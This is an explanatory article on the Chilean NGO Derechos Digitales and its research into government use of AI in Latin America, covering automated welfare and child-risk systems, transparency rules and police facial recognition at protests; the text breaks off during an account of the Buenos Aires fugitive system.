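# Derechos Digitales and its work on artificial intelligence in Latin America

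## What is Derechos Digitales, and how did it come to work on AI?

Derechos Digitales, Spanish for "digital rights", is a non-profit organisation based in Santiago, Chile. It works across Latin America, researching and defending human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to information as they apply to digital technology. When it began in 2005, it worked on copyright and free software. Since 2019 it has also studied how the region's governments use artificial intelligence (AI), and it argues before legislatures, courts and international bodies about how the law should limit that use.

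### Origins, people and networks

The earliest text on the organisation's website dates from 5 May 2005 and explains free software, meaning programs whose users may study, change and share the code. Derechos Digitales firmly supported it. That month Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela, its founder and director at the time, wrote that the internet could give ordinary citizens the same chance to speak as large economic groups, and he called intellectual property a "gag" on expression. Looking back after twenty years, Derechos Digitales said it was founded on the belief that technology would help democratise rights that much of the population could not exercise. It also conceded that for a long time its allies came mainly from technical and legal circles, which kept its work in a niche of human rights activism.

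Derechos Digitales' first major initiative was to join Creative Commons, the movement behind standard licences that let authors permit copying in advance, and to adapt those licences for Chile. By 2012 it was campaigning against parts of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement then under negotiation. It later turned to privacy. According to its *20 years defending digital rights*, the first Chilean edition of *Who Has Your Back?*, a report that pressed companies to disclose how they handle personal data, came out in 2017. Allied organisations then produced their own editions elsewhere in the region. The co-directors told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network to which the organisation belongs, that they made this shift because a handful of companies had come to control the services people use and governments had begun to use the same technologies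 for questionable ends.

María Paz Canales, a lawyer from the founding group, became executive director in 2017, according to her World Economic Forum profile. Derechos Digitales announced in *The Start of a New Cycle* that she would step down on 1 September after four years, which puts the handover in 2021. J. Carlos Lara, a Chilean lawyer, and Jamila Venturini, a Brazilian journalist and researcher, replaced her as co-directors and still run the organisation.

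Derechos Digitales' staff page, *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*, lists 17 people from nine countries, with only five from Chile. The staff has become more regional than the board, whose three members are all Chilean. The page lists no research coordinator. Two people with that title, one of them responsible for technology and labour, left during 2025, and policy staff and outside consultants now do much of the research.

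The organisation belongs to more than 20 networks, and three of them matter for its AI work. It files joint reports to the United Nations with APC, which published the most recent one, a December 2025 submission on AI, cultural rights and the right to development. In 2025, AlSur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights organisations, issued a study of surveillance in seven countries. The Cyber Policy Research Centers Network links research groups in the Global South, the poorer or less powerful countries that mostly receive technologies and rules made elsewhere. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funds that network.

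### Money and independence

*Anual Report 2025* (Wahnish, 2026) puts the organisation's 2025 revenue at 1,026,775,532 Chilean pesos, somewhat over one million US dollars. That was about 13% less than the 2024 figure of 1,186,556,026 pesos in Derechos Digitales' *Annual Report 2024*.

The 2024 report names seven donors: Internews Network, New Venture Fund, the Tides Foundation, the Mott Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and IDRC. Together they supplied at least 77% of revenue, with no single donor supplying more than 22.57%. Some individual grants are public. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for Derechos Digitales' exploration of interventions around labor* records $275,000 for work on labour and digital rights between October 2023 and June 2026, including $200,000 added in May 2024.

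IDRC has supported the AI programme from the start. According to its health programme AI4GH, IDRC is a Crown corporation, owned by the Canadian state, that was established in 1970 to fund research for developing countries. Derechos Digitales joined the IDRC-funded network in 2019 with the stated aim of building the capacity to influence how Latin America regulates and uses AI. IDRC and Canada's foreign ministry later funded a comparative index of responsible AI in more than 120 countries and an accompanying small-grants programme. IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists studies by Derechos Digitales among the outputs. The published total of CAD 2,998,974 covers the whole 27-month project and does not show how much Derechos Digitales received.

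Derechos Digitales' funding somewhat affects its claim to independence. In *How We Are Funded*, the organisation calls itself independent, attributes its income to foundations, cooperation agencies and civil society groups, and says that external auditors check its use of the money. The seven named donors include no Latin American governments or technology companies, although Omidyar Network's money comes from eBay's founder. The organisation can therefore criticise governments in the region and technology companies without losing a main source of income. But it depends on North American philanthropy and one Canadian state agency, and funders of that kind influence which subjects get studied. This is awkward for an organisation that objects to agendas set in the Global North (the richer countries where most AI companies and rules originate). Nothing in the published accounts suggests that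 a donor has changed a finding.

### Four kinds of work

Research is the first use of the money, and the AI case studies are the best-known example. A more recent one is a 2025 comparison of regulatory "sandboxes" in Latin America and Europe. Sandboxes let companies try out AI systems under relaxed or supervised rules.

Derechos Digitales submits its research to official bodies that write rules or reports. In 2025 it sent the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers a paper on AI in Latin American courts, which served as an input to the rapporteur's report that July. It also spoke at a regional hearing on AI and human rights before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

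In court, Derechos Digitales mostly acts as *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers the judges an opinion on a case between other parties. Its main AI target in these cases has been facial recognition, but some of its briefs aren't about AI. In 2025 it filed one with Ecuador's Constitutional Court against an intelligence law because of how the law would affect privacy and data protection generally.

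The last kind of work is grants and training. Derechos Digitales (2026) reported that Venturini used the case studies in a workshop at an anti-corruption conference in Punta Cana on 1 December 2026, where journalists and activists practised examining automated systems that states use. In a separate call, Derechos Digitales (2026) offers journalists support for investigations into technology, power and human rights. The organisation also gives money to local groups through two small funds, mostly for work on digital security, surveillance and online violence. Wahnish counted 195 applications to the funds in 2025, almost a third more than the 149 in 2024. The money awarded fell by about a quarter, from more than $175,000 shared by 33 recipients to a little over $130,000 shared by 25.

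### How the AI programme grew

*What Do We Talk When We Talk About AI* (Canales, 2020) surveyed algorithmic decision-making in Latin America and its effect on human rights. It appeared in March 2020 as part of the 2019 edition of *Latin America in a Glimpse*, the organisation's annual series. Its subtitle refers to "algorithmic decision-making", a wider category than machine learning. Here, an automated decision system is any software that makes a decision about a person or helps an official make it. A points formula in a spreadsheet can qualify, and like a neural network, it can lead to someone losing a benefit.

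The survey led to "Inteligencia Artificial e Inclusión" (artificial intelligence and inclusion), a project that studies individual systems more closely. Derechos Digitales' *About this project* describes the first four case studies, which local researchers and organisations such as Colombia's Dejusticia helped to produce. They cover a job-matching service in Brazil, a tool for predicting risks to children in Chile, a case-selection system at Colombia's Constitutional Court and a COVID-19 app in Uruguay. Four more followed in 2024, from Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Paraguay, and the project now includes ten case studies and a regional comparison.

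Besides the case studies of what governments were doing, a second strand of work dealt with how people in the region might build AI differently. Derechos Digitales belongs to a feminist AI research network whose Latin American branch ran a project on the subject from 2021 to 2024. The A+ Alliance, the network's parent body, lists one study of whether anyone can develop AI that does not reproduce "logics of oppression". The study draws on the daily experience of seven women working in AI or data science, which is enough to show how such people see their field but not how common their experience is. The 2024 *Glimpse* covered the same theme through conversations with activists, technologists and researchers.

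In August 2024 Derechos Digitales brought academics and activists together in Rio de Janeiro to discuss AI and social justice. Its resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights And Social Justice* (2024), had IDRC's support and drew on the responsible AI index. A companion paper examined lessons from two decades of internet governance for public participation in AI policy, and recommended that participation go beyond attending meetings or submitting written comments on drafts.

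By 2026 the programme had expanded beyond government systems. It included platform work because software assigns, prices and supervises the jobs of drivers and couriers. The organisation campaigned for global labour standards at the 2025 International Labour Conference and published a study of platform work regulation in Latin America in July 2026. Content moderation is another kind of labour behind automated services. The first episode of the podcast in Derechos Digitales' *Latin America in a Glimpse* (2026) follows Horacio Espinosa, who reviewed some of the most violent material online for Meta and then spoke out about the working conditions.

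A third addition, *Inteligencia artificial y autonomía digital* (2026), recommends running AI models on one's own machine. In this column, Derechos Digitales' digital security lead, Rafael Bonifaz, lists the harms he sees in generative AI, from lost jobs to lost privacy. He still advises using it where it helps, while keeping data away from the few American and Chinese companies that run the large services. His argument is close to the case for free software that the organisation made in its early days, in 2005. The podcast and the column are lighter work than the case studies, and neither gives evidence of how widespread the problems are.

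### AI as a sociotechnical system

One idea that recurs throughout this work is that AI is a *sociotechnical system*, a technology that has to be considered together with the people, institutions, data and laws through which it operates. The final report of the feminist AI project, which IDRC hosts, uses almost that phrase and adds that such systems are "deeply entwined with power dynamics". The twenty-year review by Venturini, Lara and colleagues in *Latin America in a Glimpse* describes AI as resting on power structures that reflect historical inequalities and concentrate control in whoever owns the infrastructure and the flows of information. Derechos Digitales' *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito* (2026) concludes that when companies present AI as an autonomous and inevitable force, they make it easier to avoid answering for what they have built.

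Suppose a welfare agency buys a tool that scores applicants for a cash benefit by their risk of fraud. An engineer inspects the code and finds that it computes what the contract specifies. But the agency trained the tool on its past investigations, which were mostly in poor neighbourhoods. Officials have a few minutes for each file and seldom overrule the scores. An applicant with a high score receives a letter with no reasons and no address for an appeal. The harm comes from the past investigations, the officials' workload and the letter, none of which the engineer could discover by reading the code.

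Inspecting the algorithm is still useful. A test of error rates by district would probably expose the skew in the scores, and only someone with access to the tool or its outputs can run it. The sociotechnical view also has a weakness as a method. If everything around a system counts as part of it, a researcher can find fault with almost any deployment, and it gets harder to tell whether the software made things worse than the paper process it replaced, which requires comparing the two.

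### The Inter-American test

The other idea comes from law. The Inter-American human rights system consists of the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty, and the commission and court that apply it. A person who has exhausted the remedies at home can petition the commission in Washington, which can refer the case to the court in San José, Costa Rica, if the state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. In *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006), the Inter-American Court held that domestic judges must themselves check national law against the Convention, so an organisation can rely on the treaty in the courts of Santiago or Quito without waiting years for a ruling from San José.

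Most rights in the Convention are not absolute. In *Tristán Donoso v. Panama* (2009), a case about a lawyer's recorded telephone call, the court held that a state may restrict privacy only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. This test is usually shortened to *legality, necessity and proportionality*.

To meet the legality requirement, the welfare agency must find a law that allows it to profile applicants with the data the tool uses. A purchase contract is not enough, and a general statutory duty to prevent fraud may be too vague. To show necessity, the agency must first name a legitimate aim, and protecting public money qualifies. It must then show that the tool serves that aim and that no less intrusive method, such as random checks or a comparison with tax records, would work as well.

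Proportionality means weighing a measure's benefits against its harms. Suppose the tool flags 500 families and the agency suspends their payments. Investigators later find that 400 were ineligible, but the other 100 were entitled to the money and went three months without it. The Convention sets no ratio at which that becomes unacceptable, and reasonable judges could differ. But they would probably agree that continuing to pay people during the investigation removes most of the harm at a modest cost, which makes the suspensions hard to defend.

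A government lawyer would first argue that there is no restriction to justify, because the agency is only deciding how to distribute a limited budget. That argument is weak if the tool uses private data, since processing the data interferes with privacy whatever the agency decides. It is stronger if the tool only sorts applications by date or completeness. Much therefore depends on what data the system uses, what officials do with the result, and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

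## What did its studies of government AI find?

Between 2019 and 2024, Derechos Digitales studied ten automated systems that governments in seven Latin American countries had introduced. The best-documented harm is in Brazil, where people wrongly refused emergency aid had to sue before a human would look at their case. The researchers could not establish how well most of the other systems worked, because governments did not publish the information or would not hand it over.

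### How the researchers worked

García (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial en el Estado*, brings all ten cases together and describes the method. Derechos Digitales first searched the web, government publications and reports by international bodies for public systems that used AI. Researchers from each country then studied the chosen cases, some alone and some in teams. They came from universities, civil society and activism, and all of them examined the same five dimensions:

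- **National context:** the population, its access to technology and its economic conditions.
- **Law and institutions:** the rules that apply to the system and the bodies that supervise it.
- **Data infrastructure:** the databases behind the system, their quality and security, and whether they hold personal data.
- **Decision process:** what officials do with the output, which criteria they disclose and who answers for the result.
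- **Technical design:** what the system can do, where it may be biased and whether it suits the policy's aims.

Only the last of these is about the software alone, because the organisation takes a sociotechnical view of AI. For the last three, the researchers relied heavily on freedom-of-information requests. Many replies were late or incomplete, and some officials were reluctant to take part.

The table mostly follows *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026), which summarised the cases for the Inter-American system's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression.

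| Country | System | Purpose | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | SATPE | Predict which pupils in Guanajuato state may leave school | Staff became more aware of dropout, but it did not fall |
| Colombia | Fiscal Watson | Link similar criminal complaints for prosecutors | Data sources unclear; no published results |
| Colombia | PretorIA | Label and sort rights cases for the Constitutional Court | No privacy harm; little public explanation |
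| Brazil | SINE | Match jobseekers with vacancies | Jobseekers could not contest their profiles or matches |
| Brazil | Auxilio de Emergencia | Select recipients of pandemic aid | Fast and very wide coverage; no human review of refusals |
| Paraguay | EmpleaPY | Connect jobseekers with employers | No privacy policy; no plan for public impact studies |
| Chile | Alerta Niñez | Rank children by their risk of suffering a rights violation | Performance undisclosed; data skewed towards poorer families |
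| Chile | Urban crime prediction system | Direct police patrols | Data exaggerate crime in some districts; no external audit |
| Uruguay | CoronavirusUY | Give COVID-19 information, remote care and exposure alerts | Digital divide limited its reach; no formal evaluation |
| Argentina | Boti | Answer Buenos Aires residents' questions on WhatsApp | Vague purposes for collecting data; no way to withhold consent |

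Some of these systems are AI only in a loose sense. Technical staff at Paraguay's labour ministry told the researchers that EmpleaPY did not yet use AI and that people still matched candidates to vacancies by hand. Brazil's aid system compared databases against criteria set by law. Both still count as automated decision systems, but they are poor evidence about machine learning.

### Emergency aid in Brazil

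In April 2020 Brazil created a monthly payment of 600 reais for people without a formal job, and 1,200 for single mothers supporting a family. *Emergency Aid in Brazil* (Tavares, Fonteles and colleagues, 2022) examined how the state chose the recipients. The state automatically assessed people already in its welfare registers, and everyone else applied through an app, a website or the post office. Dataprev, a state-owned technology company, then compared each person's details with records from other government bodies and granted or refused the aid. For the 2021 round, the responsible ministry listed 34 databases for this comparison.

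More than 22 million people registered within 24 hours of the app's launch on 7 April, according to Mantilla and Camacho, and payments began on 9 April. By December the programme had 67.8 million beneficiaries, while Bolsa Família, previously the country's main cash benefit, had covered about 14 million families. Tavares and colleagues accept that automation made this reach possible, and they cite research suggesting that at least the first rounds of payments raised the incomes of the poorest Brazilians.

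Suppose a shop worker loses her job in March 2020 and applies for the benefit, but is rejected because a government database still lists her as employed. Such errors were common. García notes that one of the main employment databases had 2018 as its base year. The website shows which criterion she failed and gives her ten days to press a button marked "Dispute Analysis". She cannot add her dismissal letter, and no official reads her file. The following month Dataprev runs the comparison again with updated databases, and she gets the same answer if the old record is still there.

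Her remaining option is to go to federal court. She probably cannot afford a lawyer, and the Federal Public Defender's Office, which would represent her for free, reached only about 32% of Brazil's municipalities. The office had 467 defenders for first-instance cases, while the government, by its own count, had refused aid to more than 80 million people.

By September 2020 there were nearly 76,000 lawsuits. In one court region covering six north-eastern states, judges decided 12,923 cases on the merits and found for the applicant in 6,432, just under half. The automated process had therefore rejected thousands of people with valid claims in that region alone, and others with equally good claims presumably never reached a court. These rulings don't show what share of refusals were wrong across the country, because people with strong claims are more likely to sue.

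The system also paid people who did not meet the legal requirements. Brazil's federal audit court estimated their number at 7.3 million and improper payments at 54 billion reais. Tavares and colleagues object that auditors and the press worried too much about fraud and too little about whether the aid reached those in need. That is a fair criticism of their priorities, but the audit is still some of the best independent evidence on the system. It indicates that poor data led the system both to pay ineligible people and to reject eligible ones, so looser criteria alone would not have fixed the problem.

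The pandemic was a good reason to automate the first decision, because queues at welfare offices would have spread the virus and people needed money for food. The case for automating the appeal as well is much weaker. The state could have let applicants upload a document and kept human review for cases where the document contradicted the database. This would have reduced the number of files officials had to read, which would have reached 800,000 if even 1% of those refused had asked for a human review. The state later gave public defenders access to a Dataprev system for filing certain kinds of challenge, but those also received an automatic answer.

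The software also made the rules harder to change. Applicants needed a valid taxpayer number, and some Indigenous people had to travel from remote villages during the pandemic to obtain or correct one. The state of Pará won an order suspending the requirement. A higher court then lifted the order, reasoning that Dataprev would have to rework its platform, which would delay payments.

### Risk scores for children in Chile

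Alerta Niñez ("child alert") scores each child's risk of having their rights violated in the future. Municipal children's offices use the scores to decide which families to contact first. Valderrama's fact sheet on the system lists it as a pilot that started in March 2019.

Chile's social development ministry trained the models on records from child protection, early-childhood and education services, a social register of households, and neighbourhood data, including crime figures for areas within 300 and 1,000 metres of a child's home. García explains that the models' score appears in one column beside other alerts, and that local coordinators can depart from the order it proposes. The ministry argues that caseworkers cannot visit everyone, and that ranking families lets them help before a child comes to harm.

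In *The Child Alert System*, Valderrama (2021) doubts that the ranking treats families equally. Poorer families have more contact with welfare services, so they leave more records. If two children face the same danger at home, but one's family has claimed benefits for years and the other's parents pay for private help, the first child's file may contain a dozen warning signs and the second's almost none. The model can then overestimate risk among poor families and miss children at risk in richer ones. A poor family could receive useful support as a result, or an unwelcome visit from officials it never approached.

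The ministry could have addressed some of these doubts by publishing how the models performed, but it used the "pilot" label to justify withholding information. Key officials also refused interviews. Valderrama found that the original tender was geared towards a single bidder and set no criteria for data ethics, transparency or justice. According to Mantilla and Camacho, the only known consultation during the tender was a set of interviews with five experts in data management and child protection.

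A ministry can reasonably keep some details of a pilot private, since early results can mislead and children's records need strong protection, but it can still publish overall error rates and the list of variables. This pilot was already affecting families. Valderrama's study does not show that the system harmed any particular child, or that it protected children better than caseworkers had without it.

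### School dropout in Mexico and case selection in Colombia

SATPE, run by the education ministry of Guanajuato state, produces a list of pupils ranked by their risk of leaving school. Schools are then supposed to help those pupils stay. The state built SATPE with the World Bank, with participation from Microsoft and the US aid agency USAID. The system combines enrolment, attendance and marks with learning indicators and information about schools and teachers. The privacy notice for parents mentions operational and statistical uses of the data but has no specific provisions for SATPE.

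Mantilla and Camacho report that SATPE made school staff more aware of dropout without reducing it. They attribute this to the organisation's 2024 case study but give no dropout rates, dates or comparison with schools outside the programme. García describes the system's data and aims but does not report any effect on dropout. Mantilla and Camacho's claim is plausible but thinly supported. Even if dropout did not fall, the reason would be unclear. The predictions may have been poor, or they may have been accurate but reached schools that had no money or staff to act on them. Comparing similar schools with and without SATPE, and recording what help each listed pupil received, could show which explanation is right.

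The findings on PretorIA, a system used by Colombia's Constitutional Court, were more favourable. The court reviews a small share of the country's *tutelas*, actions that anyone can bring to protect a fundamental right. PretorIA analyses the text of lower-court rulings, labels them with categories that court staff have defined, and produces summaries and statistics, but judges still choose which cases to review.

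The PretorIA researchers found no harm to privacy. Lower courts already had to send these rulings to the Constitutional Court, so the system gave the court no new personal data. PretorIA can work on anonymised text and does not predict anything about the people involved, unlike Alerta Niñez, which pools records from many agencies to produce a score for a child. But the researchers criticised the court for explaining the system too little, and they called for close technical supervision because public trust in case selection matters.

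### What the cases have in common

The most consistent problem the studies found was a lack of information. Fiscal Watson is a product of the American company IBM, whose intellectual property rights keep the system's inner workings secret, and Colombia's prosecution service publishes nothing on how well it performs. The Buenos Aires city government gave vague answers to many questions about Boti and had not replied to a second request when the study ended, even though the city has an access-to-information law. In Uruguay, by contrast, anyone can ask the digital government agency for the source code of CoronavirusUY.

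Few governments consulted the public. Brazil interviewed users of SINE, its national employment service, but involved no civil society organisations. Uruguay built its COVID-19 app without public participation. There was no later evaluation, which the urgency of the pandemic only partly excuses.

Data protection was often weak, and in two cases governments exposed personal information. Buenos Aires' ombudsman investigated a complaint in 2022 and confirmed that anyone who knew another person's identity number and phone number could obtain sensitive information, such as COVID-19 test results, through Boti. Brazil's government published the full names of emergency aid recipients and the amounts they received, in the name of accountability. It also explained too little about decisions in the aid programme.

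Foreign companies supplied several systems. Microsoft provided the AI tools for SINE under a 2020 agreement, and the researchers feared that the company could influence employment policy and gain strategic data about Brazil's labour market. Boti runs on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. But governments can avoid this dependence. The Brazilian state owns Dataprev, and Paraguay's ministry replaced a Swiss company's software with a version it wrote itself.

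The New Development Bank lent Brazil $1 billion for the emergency aid, the Inter-American Development Bank lent $400 million and France's development agency lent €130 million. These loans partly reimbursed payments to recipients, and nothing in the study suggests that the lenders chose the software.

While looking for cases to study, the organisation found several other policies that used AI, or were supposed to, but that governments had dropped too early for it to study. García attributes this to funding that ended after the pilot and to changes of government, but does not count the abandoned projects.

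### How strong is the evidence?

García calls the studies exploratory, and they cannot show how common these problems are. Derechos Digitales chose the ten cases from what it could find in open sources. It also excluded discontinued projects, which biased the selection towards systems that survived and may be better than the rest. Only two of the ten cases, Boti and CoronavirusUY, involve a chatbot, while a University of the Andes database cited by Mantilla and Camacho lists 157 government chatbots in Latin America.

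Another weakness is that five of the studies date from 2021. Brazil's emergency aid ended in October of that year. The 2026 summary describes Alerta Niñez, the Chilean crime prediction system and EmpleaPY as they were when the researchers examined them, so it is weak evidence of how they work today.

The findings also differ in strength. Court rulings and official audits support the account of Brazil's aid, and the ombudsman confirmed the flaw in Boti. The case against the Chilean crime prediction system depends more on inference. Police in 58 stations used it to choose where to patrol, based on past reports and arrests and on the location of places such as banks and bus stops. If officers make more arrests wherever they patrol, the new arrests can justify further patrols in the same district. This feedback loop is a serious risk, and Chile's comptroller did find faults in how the police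 stored and secured data. But showing that the loop occurred would require comparing the predictions with a measure of crime that does not depend on where police go, such as a victim survey.

Governments' own figures are not good evidence of success either. EmpleaPY had about 64,000 registered jobseekers and more than 16,000 "intermediations", or introductions to employers, in six months, but an introduction doesn't always lead to a job. Boti reached 26 million interactions a month in early 2022, which is better evidence of demand for COVID-19 information and appointments than of good answers. A companion system that analyzed recordings of coughs reportedly identified suspected infections with 86% effectiveness, but that figure means little without data on how many infections the system missed and how many healthy people it flagged.

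Access to public information is a right, and García argues that existing transparency laws already oblige states to disclose how they use AI. A ministry that withholds a system's error rates without a lawful reason breaches that right even if the system works perfectly. Under the Inter-American test, the state must also justify any restriction of rights, so missing evidence counts against the government in a legal argument. This gives Derechos Digitales a good reply to a sceptic who says that much of the project documents missing information and presents it as harm. But it doesn't show that a secret system is inaccurate, and nobody can infer from a refused interview that Alerta Niñez misjudged a child.

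### Transparency rules in Chile and Colombia

According to Mantilla and Camacho, as of March 2026 no country in the region had passed adequate legislation on how the state develops, buys and uses AI. Chile and Colombia had adopted rules that rank below legislation and address many of the problems in the case studies.

Chile's Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, issued Resolution 371 in August 2024. It recommends that public bodies publish what kind of automated system they use and for which service, who supplied it, what data it processes, how it works and where people can complain. They should also identify the administrative act that introduced the system and disclose any impact assessments. They should not refuse information requests because a system is complex or opaque. The recommendations cover ministries, municipalities, the police and the armed forces.

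Colombia's rules began with a dispute over the source code of CoronApp, the country's COVID-19 app. In ruling T-067 of 2025, the Constitutional Court ordered national standards on algorithmic transparency. The inspector general's office and the ombudsman responded that September with Joint Directive 007. It requires public bodies to publish each system's name, purpose, developer, stage of deployment and use of data, along with a contact for anyone who wants to object to a result or request a review. They must also assess a system's impact before deploying it, update the published information every year and include disclosure duties in contracts with suppliers. A monitoring group that includes civil society is to meet at least twice a year. The directive states that it is binding within the public administration, although it does not directly create individual rights or obligations.

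Rules like these would have helped in several of the ten cases. If Colombia's directive had applied in Chile, the ministry could not have withheld information about Alerta Niñez on the grounds that it was a pilot, because it would have had to publish the system's stage of deployment. Contract clauses would give prosecutors more leverage to obtain information about Fiscal Watson from IBM. The refused applicant in Brazil would have had someone to contact, though this would have helped only if that person could correct the decision.

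In March 2026 Mantilla and Camacho reported that authorities were not complying with Colombia's directive or Chile's resolution. They do not say how many public bodies they checked or what they counted as compliance, so the finding is better evidence of a widespread problem than of a total failure. It also means something different in each country, because Colombia's directive was binding but only five months old, while Chile's resolution had been in place for a year and a half but only made recommendations. Chilean bodies could ignore the resolution without violating it, and the Council for Transparency had not monitored how many followed its advice.

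## What does it say about surveillance and AI in the courts?

Derechos Digitales wants states to end mass surveillance of peaceful protests and to stop adopting AI in the courts until they have regulated it. Its best evidence on surveillance comes from Buenos Aires, where a judge suspended a facial recognition system in 2022 after finding that the city had obtained data on millions of people nobody was looking for. Neither the organisation nor the governments it criticises can show how often such systems make mistakes, how much they reduce crime or whether AI shortens court delays.

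### Two surveys of facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify the person. Unlike a fingerprint reader, it works at a distance, so the police can use it on people in the street without their knowledge.

AlSur, the consortium to which Derechos Digitales belongs, has surveyed facial recognition systems twice. Venturini and Garay's *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* reports the first survey, for which member organisations collected data in nine countries in April and May 2021. They sent information requests, interviewed officials and companies, and searched the web for uses of facial recognition in public policy, excluding shops and private banks. They found 38 initiatives, of which 22 were active, eight were upcoming, three were pilots and five had ended. Thirty served public security. The researchers recorded a legal basis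 for only 14 initiatives, and most of those laws dealt with something else, such as ordinary security cameras.

The second survey ran from late 2024 to early 2025. The researchers told Brodersen (*Reconocimiento facial*, 2025) that they had rechecked the 38 initiatives and added 45 new ones, bringing the total to 83 in 15 countries. Mantilla and Camacho sort the systems by purpose into public security (including the search for fugitives), vehicle checks, and border and migration control. They conclude from the two totals that governments' interest in buying the technology is clearly rising.

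The totals support a weaker conclusion, that the region has systems it lacked in 2021 but the pace of adoption may not have changed much. São Paulo's Smart Sampa dates from 2023, and a network in Argentina's Santa Fe province from 2024. About 31 of the first 38 initiatives dated from 2018 or later, or roughly nine a year up to the survey. The 45 new ones work out at about twelve a year, but they cover 15 countries rather than nine, and at least one, Bolivia's BOL-110, began in 2020. Part of the increase therefore comes from covering more countries.

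Both counts are also far from complete. Venturini and Garay found six initiatives in Brazil, but O Panóptico, a monitoring project that Mantilla and Camacho cite, now counts more than 516. Chatham House, a British policy institute, listed Chile among the countries that only had plans, although Venturini and Garay had counted six active initiatives there. Argentina allows a fairer comparison because both surveys covered it. Active initiatives there rose from four to six, even though Buenos Aires had switched off its own system in the meantime.

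### Suppliers, contracts and borders

Most of the technology comes from abroad. The main suppliers include IDEMIA of France, NEC of Japan, and Dahua and Hikvision of China. (Mantilla and Camacho mistakenly list Hikvision as Canadian.) Governments often keep the contracts secret. In Chile, Venturini and Garay could identify the suppliers for only one of ten initiatives, mainly because public bodies were slow to answer information requests. The digital rights group Access Now also sent 23 firms questions about their sales to governments and their safeguards against abuse, but only nine sent information, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group urges more transparency from biometric surveillance vendors in LatAm*. IDEMIA, NEC and Dahua replied, while Huawei and Hikvision declined.

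These contracts matter to anyone the police stop by mistake. They may specify who can see the images, how long the supplier keeps them and how close a match must be before the software raises an alert.

The European Union pays for some of the border equipment. Mantilla and Camacho report that its EUROFRONT programme helps Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Ecuador, Paraguay and Peru acquire biometric identification and surveillance technology. They object that the equipment goes to places where the rule of law can be weak and many migrants are vulnerable, but they do not say how many systems the EU has paid for or whom these have harmed. European companies have also sold facial recognition to Colombia and Uruguay, although the EU's AI Act restricts its use within the EU, according to a Rainforest Journalism Fund investigation.

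Governments have legitimate reasons to watch their borders. TEDIC's *Technologies and Human Rights in the Triple Border Area* (2023) describes Muralha Inteligente ("smart wall"), a Brazilian programme against smuggling and arms and drug trafficking where Brazil meets Argentina and Paraguay. It also describes a Paraguayan facial recognition system for migration control. Border officers check identity anyway, so a face match is less intrusive there than on a street. How intrusive it is depends largely on whether the agency then deletes the image or passes it on.

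### Recognition at protests

Demonstrators in a large crowd normally expect to stay anonymous. If the police can identify each face, people who have broken no law may stay at home for fear of a criminal case or the loss of a benefit. Camacho Gutiérrez (2025) made this argument to the UN Special Rapporteur on peaceful assembly on behalf of Derechos Digitales, in *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta*. She drew on three countries but documented actual use only in Argentina.

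Argentina's federal police use LUNA, a Russian facial recognition program. In March 2022, during mostly peaceful protests against an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, some people threw stones at the Congress building. According to press reports, investigators compared images from street cameras and news media with the national identity registry, and one case file gave a 99.19% probability that two images showed the same person. That figure is the software's own score, not a measure of how often it is right when searching a registry of the whole population. After clashes at a pensioners' protest in March 2025, the security ministry reportedly ordered the arrest of at least 29 people it had identified with LUNA. The outcome of those cases is unknown, and the authorities have refused to release technical or contract details.

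Peru's police announced in September 2025 that they would use facial recognition, linked to street cameras and drones, at protests in Lima on 27 and 28 September. They said it would let them deal directly with people who caused disorder or attacked officers. Mantilla and Camacho later wrote that the police had deployed the system, but they cite a news report of the announcement.

Colombia's police threatened protesters with aerial surveillance but apparently did not carry it out. During protests in November 2019, they announced a helicopter whose cameras could reportedly pick out facial features from 15 kilometres away. They later told civil society groups that they were still testing the system and had not deployed it, and prosecutors said they had identified no protesters with it. Dejusticia concluded that the announcement was an attempt to discourage protest. Such announcements can deter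 people whether or not the cameras work, so Camacho Gutiérrez asks states to stop making them.

In his first speech as president of Argentina in 2023, Javier Milei said the government would use facial recognition to identify protesters who received state benefits and would suspend their payments. The slogan was "el que corta, no cobra", roughly "whoever blocks the road doesn't get paid". In March 2025 a court issued an injunction against these suspensions because they would do irreparable harm to people who were already vulnerable. Camacho Gutiérrez found no public figures on how many people, if any, had lost benefits.

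The best evidence of deterrence comes from Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), which draws on interviews with 21 people in Buenos Aires, including journalists, pensioners and activists. Some went to fewer protests or chose them more carefully, and some censored themselves on social media. The interviews show that the effect exists but do not measure how many people stay away. They also cannot separate the effect of cameras from fear of the police, which may be stronger because Argentina has given federal forces the power to break up protests without a warrant.

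A government can reply that throwing stones is a crime and that identifying a suspect from a photograph is ordinary police work. That is a good reply in the case of the 2022 protests, because investigators were looking for people who had damaged a building. It is a weak defence of scanning everyone at a march, and an even weaker defence of cutting benefits, which would punish a whole household for what one member did.

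### The Buenos Aires fugitive system

CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre (2025) warned in a submission on counter-terrorism that governments could put facial recognition bought for public safety to other uses. CELS and Vía Libre, both Argentine groups, had already fought such a case in Buenos Aires.

The city introduced its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in April 2019. El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes* reported that Diego Santilli, then deputy head of the city government, argued that no human could remember thousands of faces and promised that the city would use the software only to find people wanted by the courts. According to Venturini and Garay, the city hired a local firm, Danaide, for about $1.5 million without a tender, and the software reportedly came from NtechLab of Russia.

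That year the police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days. According to Derechos Digitales, he tried to explain the mistake, but the authorities corrected it only while moving him to a provincial prison. Brodersen writes that the real fugitive had the same name, which suggests that the error was in the wanted list rather than the facial match.

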